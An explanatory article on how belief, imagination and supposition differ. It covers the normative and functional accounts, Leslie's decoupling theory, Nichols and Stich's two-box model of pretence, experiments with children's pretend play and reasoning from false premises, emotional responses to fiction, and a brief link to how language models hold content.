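# Belief, imagination and supposition: what tells them apart, in minds and in neural networks

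## What is being compared?

Belief, imagination and supposition are three ways a mind can hold the same content, such as "the cup is full". Someone who believes this takes the cup to really be full. Someone who imagines it treats the cup as full in a game, a story or a daydream, and someone who supposes it uses it as a premise to work out what follows. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what distinguishes the three. A version of the same question now arises for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

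A woman believes that a cup is full because she watched someone pour the tea. She carries it slowly and adds no more. If she knocks it over with her elbow, she concludes that the cup is empty and the table is wet, and she gets a cloth. If she had looked inside before knocking it over and found it dry, she would have stopped believing that it was full.

A child at a make-believe tea party may draw much the same conclusions about an empty toy cup as someone who believed it held tea. If somebody tips it over, then in the game the cup is empty and the table is wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) uses this stock example to show how closely the inferences of imaginers can follow those of believers. But the child does not expect the real tablecloth to feel damp, and seeing that the cup is dry does not spoil the game.

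A waiter wonders whether a tray will balance. He supposes that the cup on it is full and works out that the extra weight would tip the tray. He never tries to drink from the cup. When he no longer needs the premise, he drops it and keeps only the conditional belief that the tray will tip if the cup is full.

### Content, attitude and role

A person can believe, imagine or suppose that the cup is full. The content, that the cup is full, is the same in each case and can be true or false, but the attitude differs. A propositional attitude is the mental state of having a stance, such as believing or imagining, towards a content of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S picks out a person, A an attitude and P a sentence that expresses the content. The verb can also be "hopes" or "doubts".

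Taking a content to be true is not enough to distinguish belief from imagination and supposition. As the philosopher Neil Sinhababu points out in *Imagination and Belief*, to imagine that the cup is full is also to imagine that it is true that the cup is full. Nishi Shah and David Velleman, in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), use the word "acceptance" for what believing, assuming and imagining have in common, which is that they all involve regarding a content as true. To desire something, by contrast, is to regard it as something to be made true. The problem is then to say how believing a content differs from the other ways of accepting it.

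Many answers appeal to a state's functional role, meaning what typically causes the state and what it typically causes. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) divide this role into three parts. Input conditions are the events that produce or revise a belief, such as seeing tea poured into a cup. Internal conditions are how the belief interacts with other mental states. For example, the belief that the cup is full and the belief that someone has tipped it together cause the belief that the table is wet. Output conditions are the actions the belief leads to, such as carrying the cup slowly. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because it plays this role, whatever it is made of.

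Writers in this field often use the phrase "belief box" as shorthand for the role that all of a person's beliefs share. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich add a "possible worlds box" for pretended contents. They explain that putting states in the same box means that those states share an important cluster of causal properties that other states lack. The states may be scattered through the brain and may differ a good deal among themselves. Failing to find the shared causal pattern would therefore count against a box theory, but failing to find a single place where the brain keeps its beliefs would not.

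### Two senses of "imagining"

The word "imagine" covers two things that often occur together. Neil Van Leeuwen separates them in *Imagination and Action*. Attitude imagining, which he also calls propositional imagining, is the attitude of taking something as pretended or fictional. Imagistic imagining is representing something in a mental image, whatever attitude one takes towards it.

Someone who pictures King's College in flames, and takes the scene to be fictional, is imagining in both the imagistic and the attitude sense. Someone who reads a news alert about a real fire there may form the same picture while believing that the college is burning. She is imagining only in the imagistic sense. In Van Leeuwen's example, a person crossing a dark bedroom uses a mental image of the armchair's location to steer round it. That image belongs to a belief, while the image that guides a hand stroking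 a pretend cat belongs to an attitude imagining.

In *Imaginative Beliefs*, Myers distinguishes content, attitude and format, which can vary independently. Format is how a representation encodes its content, and a photograph and a sentence might encode the same scene differently. Belief is a kind of attitude and imagery is a kind of format, so one state can be both. In his main example, a cook called Madelyn pictures her leftover soup fitting into a large container and reaches for that container. Had she noticed more soup in the pot, she would have pictured more. Myers concludes that her imagining is itself a belief. A critic could reply that the image only accompanies a separate belief, but format and attitude would still be distinct.

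Philosophers disagree about whether attitude imagining can occur without imagery. Van Leeuwen has argued that it can, since a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* imagines that elves live for ever, and no mental picture could last long enough to show that. Others, including Amy Kind, tie imagining much more closely to images. Belief contrasts with attitude imagining rather than with mental imagery. People picture real fires as well as invented ones, so vividness is a poor guide to whether they believe what they picture.

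### Truth as the mark of belief

Philosophers have distinguished believing from imagining in two main ways. The normative way distinguishes them by what counts as getting things right. *The Aim of Belief*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the contrast with the example that there is something wrong with believing that snow is black, but not with imagining it. The usual slogan is that belief aims at truth.

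Taken literally, the slogan that belief aims at truth fits few beliefs. A person who glances at a table and sees a full cup comes to believe that the cup is full without aiming at anything. Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard of correctness for belief from its aim, but he and Shah gave up the derivation in their joint paper. They argue that if "aiming" includes automatic processes such as perception, the fact that a process tracks the truth does not establish that the beliefs it produces ought to be true.

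Their revised account has two independent parts. First, to conceive of a state as a belief is to conceive of it as "regulated for truth", meaning that it responds to evidence and reasoning in ways that tend towards truth. Second, it is to apply a standard by which the state is correct if and only if its content is true. An assumption is not regulated for truth, since people adopt it because it is useful to an argument and keep it for as long as it stays useful.

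The argument for adding the second part begins with how people deliberate. Someone who asks whether to believe that the cup is full can answer only by asking whether it is full. Shah and Velleman call this transparency. Supposing is different, because the waiter may have good reason to suppose that the cup is full even if he can see that it is empty. Responsiveness to evidence could explain transparency without a standard of correctness if beliefs responded to nothing but evidence, but then no product of wishful thinking would be a belief. If the requirement is weakened enough to admit wishful beliefs, it no longer explains why the question of truth excludes every other consideration. A standard built into the concept of belief explains both transparency and wishful beliefs, since people apply the concept when they deliberate about what to believe, but can think wishfully without applying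 it.

In other versions, the norm is a standard that the believer applies. John Urmson proposed in 1967 that a man who tells how he conducted the defence in a trial is remembering if his success depends on whether he really did so, and imagining if he only has to be interesting or plausible. Lloyd Humberstone held that to believe something, a person must intend the attitude to count as successful only if its content is true.

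Sinhababu (2013), in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, agrees that beliefs ought to be true but denies that applying this norm to a state is what makes it a belief. He offers counterexamples in which the norm isn't applied to a belief, and others in which it is applied to a state that isn't a belief.

To show that the norm is not sufficient, he describes a man who thinks it unjust to imagine that someone loves him unless she does. The man knows that she doesn't, but he gets carried away and vividly imagines that she does. He has applied a norm of truth to his fantasy and broken it, yet he has not come to believe that she loves him. The same can happen with supposition. Vera resolves never even to assume a falsehood, then does so by mistake while building a *reductio*, an argument that assumes a claim in order to refute it. She has broken her rule without believing the claim.

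Priscilla is a counterexample to the claim that believing requires applying a norm of truth. She is a pragmatist who thinks that her mental states should be useful and that their truth doesn't matter. If the claim were right, she would have no beliefs at all, which is implausible. A defender might answer that Priscilla still accepts the norm deep down, since she readily forms unwelcome beliefs on good evidence. Sinhababu replies that the same reasoning would imply that every wishful thinker accepts a norm of wishful thinking.

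This seems decisive against Humberstone's version, but less so against Shah and Velleman's. Strictly, they require only that whoever classifies a state as a belief apply the norm to it, and an observer can do that for Priscilla. But Sinhababu notes that they also expect observers to defer to the subject about which attitude she holds. Without that deference, whether Priscilla believes something would depend on other people's normative judgements and not on facts about her. Shah and Velleman's analysis of the concept may survive this, but it gives little help in identifying which attitude a particular state is. The part that does help, regulation for truth, already concerns causes.

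### The functional tests

The functional approach distinguishes these states directly by their causes and effects. Sinhababu thinks that these are enough, and that a norm of truth could not explain them anyway. He argues that Priscilla forms beliefs by looking and acts on them like anybody else, and that no rule about truth will make a runaway fantasy respond to what the person having it sees. Six functional tests recur in the literature.

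- Use in inference: beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce new beliefs, and imaginings combine with other imaginings to produce new imaginings.
- Guidance of action: a belief, together with a desire, typically leads a person to act as if its content were true.
- Quarantining: imagined contents typically do not affect beliefs and actions outside the imaginative episode.
- Evidence sensitivity: people tend to revise or give up a belief when evidence tells against its content.
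- Setting independence: a belief guides thought and action in every situation, and not only inside a game, story or ritual.
- Voluntary control: people can imagine or suppose almost anything at will, but they cannot believe at will.

Sinhababu illustrates the last of these with a person who intends to imagine someone juggling pineapples in front of her and succeeds at once. If she intends to believe that someone is juggling pineapples in front of her, she will fail unless she hires a juggler to do it.

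Some of the tests distinguish the attitudes more clearly than others. Inference is the closest to being agreed on, and it separates the attitudes mainly because people don't combine what they believe with what they imagine when they draw conclusions. A man who imagines that his house is on fire and that he is an indestructible superhero, while believing that fire endangers him, does not conclude that he is in danger, either in reality or in the fantasy. Guidance of action is more contentious. Shah and Velleman deny that it distinguishes belief, because people also act on assumptions and perhaps on imaginings. Sincere assertion falls under the same test, since asserting is a kind of action. A man asked at a party whether he is dating the friend beside him may briefly imagine that he is, but he will say no. A storyteller does state what he imagines, but without deceiving anyone.

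All six tests describe tendencies. As Myers observes, people sometimes believe against their evidence and act against their beliefs, and delusions and religious convictions are hard to classify because they have only some of the usual features of belief. No single test can therefore show whether a state is a belief. Supposition resembles imagining on several of the tests, especially voluntary control, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a kind of imagining.

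### Terms for neural networks

A language model is a network of simple connected units that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its weights are the strengths of the connections. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the momentary values of the units while the network processes a text. That text is the context, which includes instructions, the user's words and the model's own output so far. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, usually by changing the weights. A statement such as "The cup is full" can enter a model through the context, for the length of a conversation, or through the weights, where it may last beyond it.

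The difference between believing and imagining matters for language models because a model can produce the same sentence, such as "The cup is full", when it is playing a role, following a request or giving its own answer.

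## How does the two-box model explain pretending without believing?

A child who pretends that an empty cup is full still believes that it is empty, and she rarely confuses the pretence with the belief. One influential explanation is that her mind keeps what she pretends in a separate workspace from her beliefs. Nichols and Stich set out this two-box model in detail, building on an earlier theory from developmental psychology.

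### A banana for a telephone

In *Pretense and Representation* (1987), the psychologist Alan Leslie asked how a child can think about a banana as if it were a telephone. Children begin to pretend between 18 and 24 months of age, while they are still learning what bananas and telephones are. If a child's mind simply linked its symbol for telephones to the banana in her hand, the symbol would come to cover bananas as well, and her idea of telephones would be muddled. She could also no longer play the game, since she could hardly pretend that a banana was a telephone if she already counted it as one. Leslie called this problem "representational abuse".

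Storing pretended properties as knowledge would cause similar problems. If a child stored "this empty cup contains water" among the things she knows, she could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it. Other people's pretending would mislead her too. Toddlers learn what telephones are for partly by watching adults talk into them, so a child who saw her mother talk into a banana would be likely to conclude that bananas are for talking into.

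Pretending also differs from making a mistake. Someone who jumps up because he thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but he isn't pretending. A pretender perceives the real situation correctly while she pretends. So her mind needs two representations of the same banana at once, and some way to stop one from corrupting the other.

According to Leslie, the mind's ordinary, "primary" representations describe the world literally, as in "this is a banana". To pretend, the mind copies one of these and "decouples" the copy, cutting it off from its usual causes and effects. The mind can then change the copy to "this banana is a telephone", while the original stays the same and keeps guiding ordinary thought. Leslie marks decoupled copies with quotation marks because quoting a sentence has a similar effect. Someone who reports that John said "The king of France is bald"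 is not claiming that France has a king.

Because the copy alone does not specify who is pretending, Leslie ties it to an agent and an attitude, as in I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea" or Mother PRETENDS "that banana is a telephone". He writes PRETEND in capitals because it stands for a concept in the child's mind, not the English word. The representation also needs an anchor, a real object that the pretence is about, because the mother is pretending something about this particular banana, not bananas in general.

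A conclusion drawn from a decoupled premise is also decoupled, so a child who spills pretend tea concludes only that the table is wet in the game. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, explains in a similar way why pretending that an empty cup is full involves no contradiction. The mind checks for contradictions within the quoted part and within the unquoted part, but not between them. I PRETEND the empty cup "it is full" is not contradictory, because "empty" is outside the quotation marks and "full" is inside. I PRETEND the cup "it is both empty and full" is contradictory, because both words are inside.

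### The tea-party experiment

The 1994 paper also reports an experiment on whether two-year-olds can reason inside a pretence. Ten children aged 26 to 36 months (mean 32.6) took part. Leslie left out two more who were uncooperative or inattentive. Each child helped an experimenter hold a birthday party for a toy seal called Sammy, with other toy animals as guests.

At one point the experimenter encouraged the child to "fill" two toy cups from a bottle with pretend juice, tea or whatever the child chose. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back beside the other, and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups were really empty throughout, so the child could not find the answer by looking. All ten children chose correctly. If they had all been guessing, this would happen about once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001).

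Other scenes at the party required different inferences. The experimenter built a "bath" out of four toy bricks, scooped a cup through it and asked what was in the cup. Nine of the ten children said something like "water". Before the bath, the experimenter had taken off a toy lamb's imaginary clothes and put them in a pile on the table. The experimenter asked nine children to dress the lamb again, and all nine went to the spot where the imaginary pile was. When Sammy emptied a "full" cup over a toy pig's head, one child wiped the pig with a tissue.

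The study tested only ten children, and a child might pass the cup test by associating an upturned cup with the word "empty". That association would not explain their success with the bath or the clothes, where the children had to keep track of things that existed only in the game. The psychologists Harris and Kavanaugh also replicated and extended the study, but drew somewhat different conclusions.

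The content of a pretence can be true, as with the upturned cup, which is empty both in the game and in reality. Leslie argues that such cases are common and that children could not develop a game without them. One child pretended to refill a cup that had become "empty" in the game. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky had earlier described two sisters whose favourite game was pretending to be sisters. Because a child can both pretend and believe the same true thing, falsity cannot be what distinguishes pretending from believing.

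### The parts of the two-box model

Leslie's theory explains how pretence stays separate from belief, but it explains less about how a pretended world fills up with detail. Nichols and Stich began by collecting examples of real pretence. Some came from records of children's play, and others from ten college students they asked to act out scenes, such as being a train or a dead cat, baking a cake or dining in a fancy restaurant. From these examples they drew five features that any theory of pretence should explain.

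Pretence starts from a premise, such as "we are having a tea party". People can reject a premise, as four-year-old Abe did when his friend proposed a monster, because it was "too scary". Once they accept a premise, they draw inferences from it. A student playing a cashier worked out that a customer paying $20 for a $4.85 order should get $15.15 back. People also embellish the pretence with details they have not inferred. When a diner asked for a sharper knife for his lamb chops, his waiter returned with an imaginary two-handed Japanese sword and then pretended to behead another guest with it by accident.

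Another feature of pretence is that it leads to suitable behaviour. One student, for example, held her arms up stiffly to show that the dead cat had rigor mortis. The last feature is that pretence has little effect on belief, which Nichols and Stich call "cognitive quarantine". The students all denied ever thinking they were really in a restaurant. The separation is not complete, however, because people usually remember quite accurately what they pretended.

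The model starts from a familiar picture of the mind, in which people have beliefs and desires, an inference mechanism that derives new beliefs from old ones, and a practical reasoning mechanism that works out what to do. Nichols and Stich add a possible worlds box, an updating mechanism and a script elaborator.

The possible worlds box is a temporary workspace. Its contents describe how the world would be given some assumption, which the person may neither believe nor want to be true. Nichols and Stich suspect that the box evolved for tasks such as planning and hypothetical reasoning, and that pretence uses it.

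A game of pretence begins when its premise enters the possible worlds box. "This is a telephone" implies very little on its own, so the mind also adds the person's beliefs, such as that people use telephones to talk to others far away. The same mechanism that draws inferences from beliefs then draws inferences from the contents of the possible worlds box. It can do this if both boxes use the same code, as Nichols and Stich suggest.

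Bringing in every belief would cause chaos, because some contradict the premise, such as the child's belief that the thing in her hand is a banana. Nichols and Stich handle this with the updating mechanism, or "UpDater", which people need whether or not they pretend. When his doctor told him that President Kennedy was dead, Stich had to change many beliefs at once and leave the rest alone. In a game, the UpDater processes the premise as it would process news, removing or altering whatever clashes with it and leaving everything else available as background. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows in detail how people update beliefs so quickly, but they argue that pretending requires no more of the mechanism than surprising news does.

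The premise and the background still leave most of a game open. People have "scripts", or stored knowledge of how a kind of situation usually goes. In a fast food restaurant, customers order, then pay and collect the food, then eat. But the script does not specify what anyone orders. One student at an imaginary Wendy's chose a small hamburger with ketchup, jumbo fries and a large sweet tea. The script elaborator makes such choices, and the beheading suggests that it can also depart from the script. Nichols and Stich do not claim to know how it works.

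The wording of the premise also matters. Nichols and Stich asked the students who were using a banana as a telephone whether they were pretending that you could sometimes peel a telephone, and the students said no. If the premise were "this banana is a telephone", it would follow that some telephones can be peeled. Nichols and Stich therefore prefer "this is a telephone", where "this" picks out the banana without describing it as one, so that facts about bananas stay out of the game.

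### The tea party, step by step

The tea party shows how the parts work together. Suppose one cup is green and the other blue. The opening premise, the overturned green cup and the conclusion that it is empty come from Nichols and Stich. The other entries follow from their account.

| What happens | Possible worlds box | Belief box |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter proposes a tea party | "We are having a tea party", with background beliefs about cups, tea and parties | "Both cups are empty" |
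| The child tips the bottle over both cups | "The green cup contains tea" and "The blue cup contains tea" replace "Both cups are empty" | "Both cups are empty" and "I tipped the bottle over them" |
| The experimenter turns the green cup upside down | "The tea has poured out" and "The green cup is empty"; "The blue cup contains tea" stays | "Both cups are empty" and "The experimenter turned the green cup over" |
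| The experimenter asks which cup is empty | No change | A new conditional belief: "If this were a tea party, the green cup would be empty and the blue cup full" |

The updating mechanism changes the possible worlds box twice. When the child "fills" the cups, it removes "the cups are empty" from that box. When the experimenter turns the green cup over, it removes "the green cup contains tea" and keeps "the blue cup contains tea". "The green cup is empty" is then in both boxes. It is in the belief box because the child can see that the cup is empty, and in the possible worlds box because she infers it from the cup being turned over.

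Four contents never enter the belief box: that the child and the experimenter are having a tea party, that the green cup contains tea, that the blue cup contains tea, and that tea has poured out. The child does form the conditional belief in the last row, which is true, and she can use it to answer the question. On this model, such conditional beliefs, together with a real desire to play along, lead a pretender to act.

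For Nichols and Stich, a box is only a shared pattern of causes and effects. They argue that if pretended contents stayed in the belief box but carried a special mark that changed how the mind treated them, the mark would amount to a second box. They say the same of Leslie's quotation marks.

This reply also limits what the second box can explain. Putting a content in a different box already means that the mind does not treat it as a belief, so the quarantine is close to true by definition. The more informative claims, which could turn out to be wrong, are that one inference mechanism serves both boxes and that the mechanism which revises beliefs also determines which of them carry over into a game. Nichols and Stich mention that the boxes might differ in one respect, because self-serving bias could distort the updating of beliefs more than the updating of imagined worlds. The psychologist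 Ziva Kunda found, for example, that heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that caffeine was bad for them.

### Does a pretender need the concept of pretending?

Nichols and Stich accept decoupling but reject the other half of Leslie's theory, that a child pretends by forming the representation I PRETEND "this cup contains tea". If that were right, she could not pretend without having the concept of pretending, and whenever she pretended, she would also have a true belief about her own attitude. Pretend play would then show that children can think about mental states roughly two years before they pass the standard tests of understanding false beliefs.

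Nichols and Stich compare pretending with wanting. A thirsty child who reaches for a glass wants water, but she doesn't need the concept of wanting to reach for it. She needs that concept only to think or talk about desires. Likewise, a child with "this cup contains tea" in her possible worlds box could play a whole game without thinking about pretending. An older child who says "I am pretending that this cup contains tea" also has a representation with that content in her belief box.

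Leslie's main argument for the concept of pretence is that children begin to recognise pretence in other people as soon as they begin to pretend themselves. In *Pretense and Representation Revisited* (2002), he contrasts this with belief. Infants have beliefs long before they can think about anyone's beliefs, because having a belief is just processing a representation in a certain way. If pretending were also just a way of processing representations, we would expect a stage when children played pretend games alone but could not understand other people's. Leslie finds no such stage and concludes that both abilities depend on a single concept. He presents this as an empirical claim, since a creature could in principle pretend without the concept. He also doubts that two-year-olds know that pretending is a mental state.

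He also argues from the fact that people pretend deliberately. To do something deliberately, a person must represent it as her goal. A child who deliberately ties her laces needs the concept of tying laces, so a child who deliberately pretends should need the concept of pretending. This seems the weaker argument, because the child may represent her goal differently. Nichols and Stich hold that she wants to behave roughly as someone in the imagined scene would, and she can want that without having the concept of pretending.

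Nichols and Stich also answer the argument from shared play. When a mother talks to a banana, her child only has to understand that she is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. This is a thought about her behaviour and requires no idea of what is in her mind.

Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, argue that this description fits far too much behaviour. A mother who mistakes a candle for an apple and tries to eat it is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if it were an apple, but she is not pretending. Neither is a mother who draws with charcoal, though her behaviour would be appropriate if the charcoal were a crayon. Children who relied on the description would take almost everything for pretence, and Friedman and Leslie know of no evidence that children make this mistake.

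The description also excludes ordinary games, such as a girl pushing a pencil along a table and saying "vroom, vroom". If the pencil were a car, it would be appropriate for her to open the door and get in, not to push it or make engine noises at it.

Smiles, knowing looks and exaggerated movements help children to recognise pretence. But Friedman and Leslie point out that these cues make what people do fit the behavioural account less well, since people do not normally wink and wave their arms when they draw with a real crayon. They also object to adding that the behaviour must be "non-serious", because judging whether someone is serious already means judging her attitude, which the account was meant to avoid.

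### Pretending as a game

In *The pretense debate*, Stich and Tarzia (2015) accept these objections and offer a new account that still does without the concept. They keep the possible worlds box but now describe pretending as a game in which the player creates events that noticeably resemble those represented in the box. They take the idea of a game from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who goes further and explains pretence without a separate attitude of imagining.

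They compare pretending to a game in which players watch a video clip and imitate it with whatever is in the room. If the clip shows a fire engine, a player might push a toy truck across the floor and wail like a siren. Anyone who can see the screen will understand what she is doing without having to think about her mind.

A child watching someone pretend can't see into the pretender's possible worlds box, so she must construct a similar scene in her own. Sometimes the pretender announces the premise. Otherwise, smiles and exaggerated gestures alert her that a game is going on, and her mind tries out premises until one produces a scene that resembles what she is watching. If her father gives a huge yawn and says loudly, in a strange voice, that he is sleepy, "Daddy is very sleepy" is an obvious premise to try. The exaggeration makes his yawn less realistic but easier to notice.

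This deals with Friedman and Leslie's examples. The mothers with the candle and the charcoal give no sign that they are playing, so their children do not look for a premise. The girl's pencil and engine noises resemble a noisy car going by, which is enough for her friends to understand her.

Stich and Tarzia then argue that Leslie's theory fails to explain how having the concept of pretending enables people to pretend or to recognise pretence. A mother who wants to pretend that a banana is a telephone holds it to her ear and says hello to Daddy. She does not point it at her daughter and say "Bang!", or slide it over the table saying "zoom". Her having the concept does not explain how she knows which of these to do, and her daughter's having it does not explain how she knows which pretence she is seeing. Stich and Tarzia use the term "concept magic" for the idea that merely having a concept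 could explain such abilities, although they doubt that any serious cognitive scientist would openly defend it.

An experiment by the psychologist Angeline Lillard makes the difficulty worse. She told children about a troll called Moe, who was hopping like a kangaroo but did not know what a kangaroo was. Four- and five-year-olds said that he was pretending to be one. To explain this result, Friedman and Leslie hold that a child can have the concept of pretending while knowing very little about it. But the less the concept involves, the harder it is to see how it could guide a game.

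Stich and Tarzia also deny that pretending is a mental state. Leslie had observed that sentences about pretending share logical features with sentences about believing. A child can pretend that the cup contains juice, or believe that it does, whether or not there is any juice in it. But sentences about saying and writing share these features too, and saying and writing are not mental states. Friedman has since also denied that pretending is a mental state. In his example, Max sits reading a book with no cup in sight. He might be imagining that a cup contains juice, but he cannot be pretending that it does, because pretending requires some behaviour. If that is right, imagining is the attitude that contrasts with belief, and pretending is one of the things people do with it.

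Stich and Tarzia's game theory is also incomplete, because they do not explain in detail how a child of 18 months finds the right premise among the many that would produce a scene somewhat like what her father is doing. Friedman and Leslie could also repeat their point about seriousness, since a child who takes her father's odd voice to mean that he is playing may already be judging his attitude. The game theory requires this cue to start the search for a premise without any such judgement, and Stich and Tarzia offer no experiment to show that it does. They claim only that their theory is better than Leslie's as it stands, and they allow that his supporters might still explain how the concept works.

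## Do beliefs and imaginings share one code?

Nichols and Stich suggest that one inference mechanism can process both beliefs and pretended contents because they are in the same "code". Nichols later developed this into the single-code hypothesis, which holds that beliefs and imaginings share one representational format, so the same mechanisms can process both. If this is right, the format of a state does not show whether a person believes its content or only imagines it.

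### What "same code" means

Nichols and Stich hold that beliefs and imaginings share a code, meaning that both get their content in the same way and that any mechanism that takes both as input treats them alike. For the inference mechanism, the pretence that Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark has the same logical form as the belief that Charles is the Prince of Wales. The code need not resemble a language. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, trace the idea to Leslie, because in his theory too the ordinary inference mechanisms process the decoupled copies.

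Under the hypothesis, believing and imagining can still be different attitudes with different overall effects. In the two-box model, the mechanism that works out what to do takes beliefs as input but not imaginings, so the two affect action differently even though they share a code. The hypothesis concerns only the mechanisms that take both. It would count against the hypothesis if one of these regularly produced different results from a belief and an imagining with the same content.

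### Reasoning from make-believe premises

At Leslie's tea party, two-year-olds worked out which cup was "empty" much as they would have with real tea. Sobel (2023), in *Understanding pretense as causal inference*, reviews experiments that compare real and pretend actions directly. Bosco and colleagues found that toddlers could follow a scene in which someone poured water into a cup and drank from it, whether the pouring and drinking were real or pretend. With a little help, they could follow the pretend version even when shoes stood in for the cups.

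The evidence from infants is harder to interpret. Onishi and colleagues found that 15-month-olds stared longer when an actor pretended to fill one cup and then "drank" from the other. Tee and Dissanayake found the same reaction when the pouring and drinking were real. Tee and Dissanayake suggest that infants notice when a sequence of actions does not fit together, which would not require them to understand the pretence.

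In the 1980s, Dias and Harris, in *Realidade X Fantasia*, tested whether older children could reason from premises they knew to be false. In one problem, an experimenter told children in Oxford that all cats bark and that Rex is a cat, and asked whether Rex barks. A child who reasons from the premises says yes, while one who relies on what she knows about cats says no. The correct answer was "yes" to four of the eight problems and "no" to the other four, so a child who always gave the same answer would get half right. The children were also asked questions such as what noise cats make, and nearly all of them knew the real facts.

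In an earlier study, five- and six-year-olds did much better when the experimenter acted out the premises with toys than when she read them aloud. To test whether the toys had helped only by reminding the children of the premises, Dias and Harris ran an experiment with 20 children, aged 6 on average, in which the experimenter hid the toys before asking half of the questions. The children averaged 3.75 correct answers out of 4 with the toys in view and 3.80 with the toys hidden.

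In a second experiment, the experimenter told 20 children, aged 5 years and 11 months on average, that a wooden box was another planet. Ten watched the toys inside through a "telescope", while the other ten only heard the experimenter describe what she saw. The first group averaged 3.90 correct answers out of 4 and the second 3.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment used no toys and compared 32 four-year-olds with 32 six-year-olds. Half of each age group heard the problems in an ordinary voice. For the other half, the experimenter pretended to come from a planet where everything was different, and said in a dramatic voice that all the cats there barked. The children had to repeat the premises before they answered, and then explain their answers. The table gives the averages per child, out of eight.

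| Age and presentation | Correct answers | Explanations from the premises | Explanations from real-world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, ordinary voice | 1.43 | 0.00 | 2.87 |
| 4 years, make-believe | 4.31 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 6 years, ordinary voice | 4.80 | 2.06 | 1.81 |
| 6 years, make-believe | 7.43 | 5.56 | 0.37 |

The children who heard the make-believe version gave more correct answers at both ages (p < 0.0001). Four-year-olds who heard the ordinary voice did far worse than chance, so they must mostly have answered from what they knew about the world. Make-believe raised the four-year-olds' average to about chance. That alone would be weak evidence of reasoning, but four-year-olds explained an answer from the premises 21 times, and all 21 answers were correct. Dias and Harris conclude that four-year-olds can remember false premises and reason from them, but are reluctant to accept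 them as a starting point.

In four related experiments published in English, Dias and Harris found that play helped most when the premises contradicted what children knew. Dias, Roazzi and colleagues later tested five-year-olds in England and Brazil, and reported in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (2005) that make-believe eliminated the differences between children who had been to school and those who had not.

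Dias and Harris attribute the difference in their third experiment to the experimenter's tone of voice, but only the make-believe group heard about another planet, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The experimenter also asked the ordinary-voice group to make believe that the stories were true, so for many children a simple request to pretend was not enough.

These results fit the single-code hypothesis, because a six-year-old who accepts that all cats bark seems to reason from it as she would from a belief. The results do not prove that beliefs and imaginings share a format, since a mind could have two formats, each with its own inference mechanism, and both mechanisms could follow the same rules. The single-code hypothesis is simpler because it needs only one mechanism.

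### Real feelings about imagined events

Abe, the boy who refused to pretend that a monster was coming, seems to have expected the game to frighten him. Adults react to imagined events too. Nichols and Stich note that psychologists often produce emotions in the laboratory by asking people to imagine something. For example, the psychologist David Buss and his colleagues found that men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

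*Imagining and believing* (Nichols, 2004) applies the single-code hypothesis to such cases. Nichols predicts that if an emotional mechanism processes an imagined content, its output "should parallel" the output it would produce if the person believed that content (quoted in Langland-Hassan, 2020, *Consuming Fictions Part III*). Suppose someone reads in Tolstoy's novel that Anna Karenina has died. "Anna has died" enters the reader's imaginative workspace, and the emotional mechanism takes it as input and produces sadness, as it would if the reader believed that a real woman called Anna had died. But the reader does not send flowers, because the content never reaches the mechanism that works out what to do.

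The philosopher Kendall Walton instead explains such feelings as part of a game of make-believe, in which readers feel a fictional emotion for Anna rather than ordinary pity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* notes that Walton does not deny that people have some genuine emotional responses to fiction. Under the single-code hypothesis, the same mechanism produces pity whether people believe or imagine that someone is suffering, so there is no need for a second kind of pity. The hypothesis also fits the psychologist Paul Harris's observation that very young children can be overcome by fear of a monster under the bed even if they know it is not real. Older children and adults can usually control such feelings.

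### When imagining feels different

People often feel much less about what they imagine than they would if they believed it. When Langland-Hassan imagines lions attacking the crowd at a circus, he feels roughly what he feels when he realises the dishwasher needs emptying. Sometimes the feeling is of a different kind. Anyone who believed a nuclear war had begun would be horrified, but audiences laugh at the end of *Dr. Strangelove*, when Slim Pickens rides a bomb to his death.

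Nichols (2006), in *Just the imagination*, admits that such cases look like clear counterexamples to the hypothesis, but answers that people's desires about real situations differ from their desires about imaginary ones. A philosopher might ask a class what duties people would have if an asteroid had killed most of humanity. The students would be devastated if they believed this had happened, because they want their families to be safe and would infer that many family members were dead. When they only imagine it, they do not draw that inference, because they have no such strong desires about an imaginary world. The emotional mechanism responds differently because it receives different contents, so its responses do not count against a shared code.

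Sinhababu gives the example of *Dr. Strangelove*. People who want to enjoy the black comedy attend to its jokes, but they would feel horror if they concentrated on the billions of deaths. This makes Nichols's reply testable, because if people elaborate an imagined disaster as fully as they would a real one, their feelings about the two should become more alike.

Langland-Hassan doubts that elaboration can explain the difference. Someone who suddenly realises that she has forgotten an important obligation feels a shock before she has worked out the consequences, while an alien-invasion film may show a disaster in great detail and leave its audience unmoved. Perhaps the audience doesn't care what happens, but Nichols uses desires only to explain why people elaborate some scenes more than others, and here the film has already supplied the details.

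An obvious remedy is to let desires affect emotions directly. In *Imagination, Emotion, and Desire*, Langland-Hassan points out that Nichols's 2004 diagram of the mind has no arrow from desires to emotions, while a similar diagram by the philosophers Aaron Meskin and Jonathan Weinberg does. The arrow seems necessary even to explain how beliefs cause emotions, since the news that the Chicago Cubs had won the World Series thrilled only people who wanted them to win. It would also explain why two people can imagine the same scene equally fully and feel differently about it.

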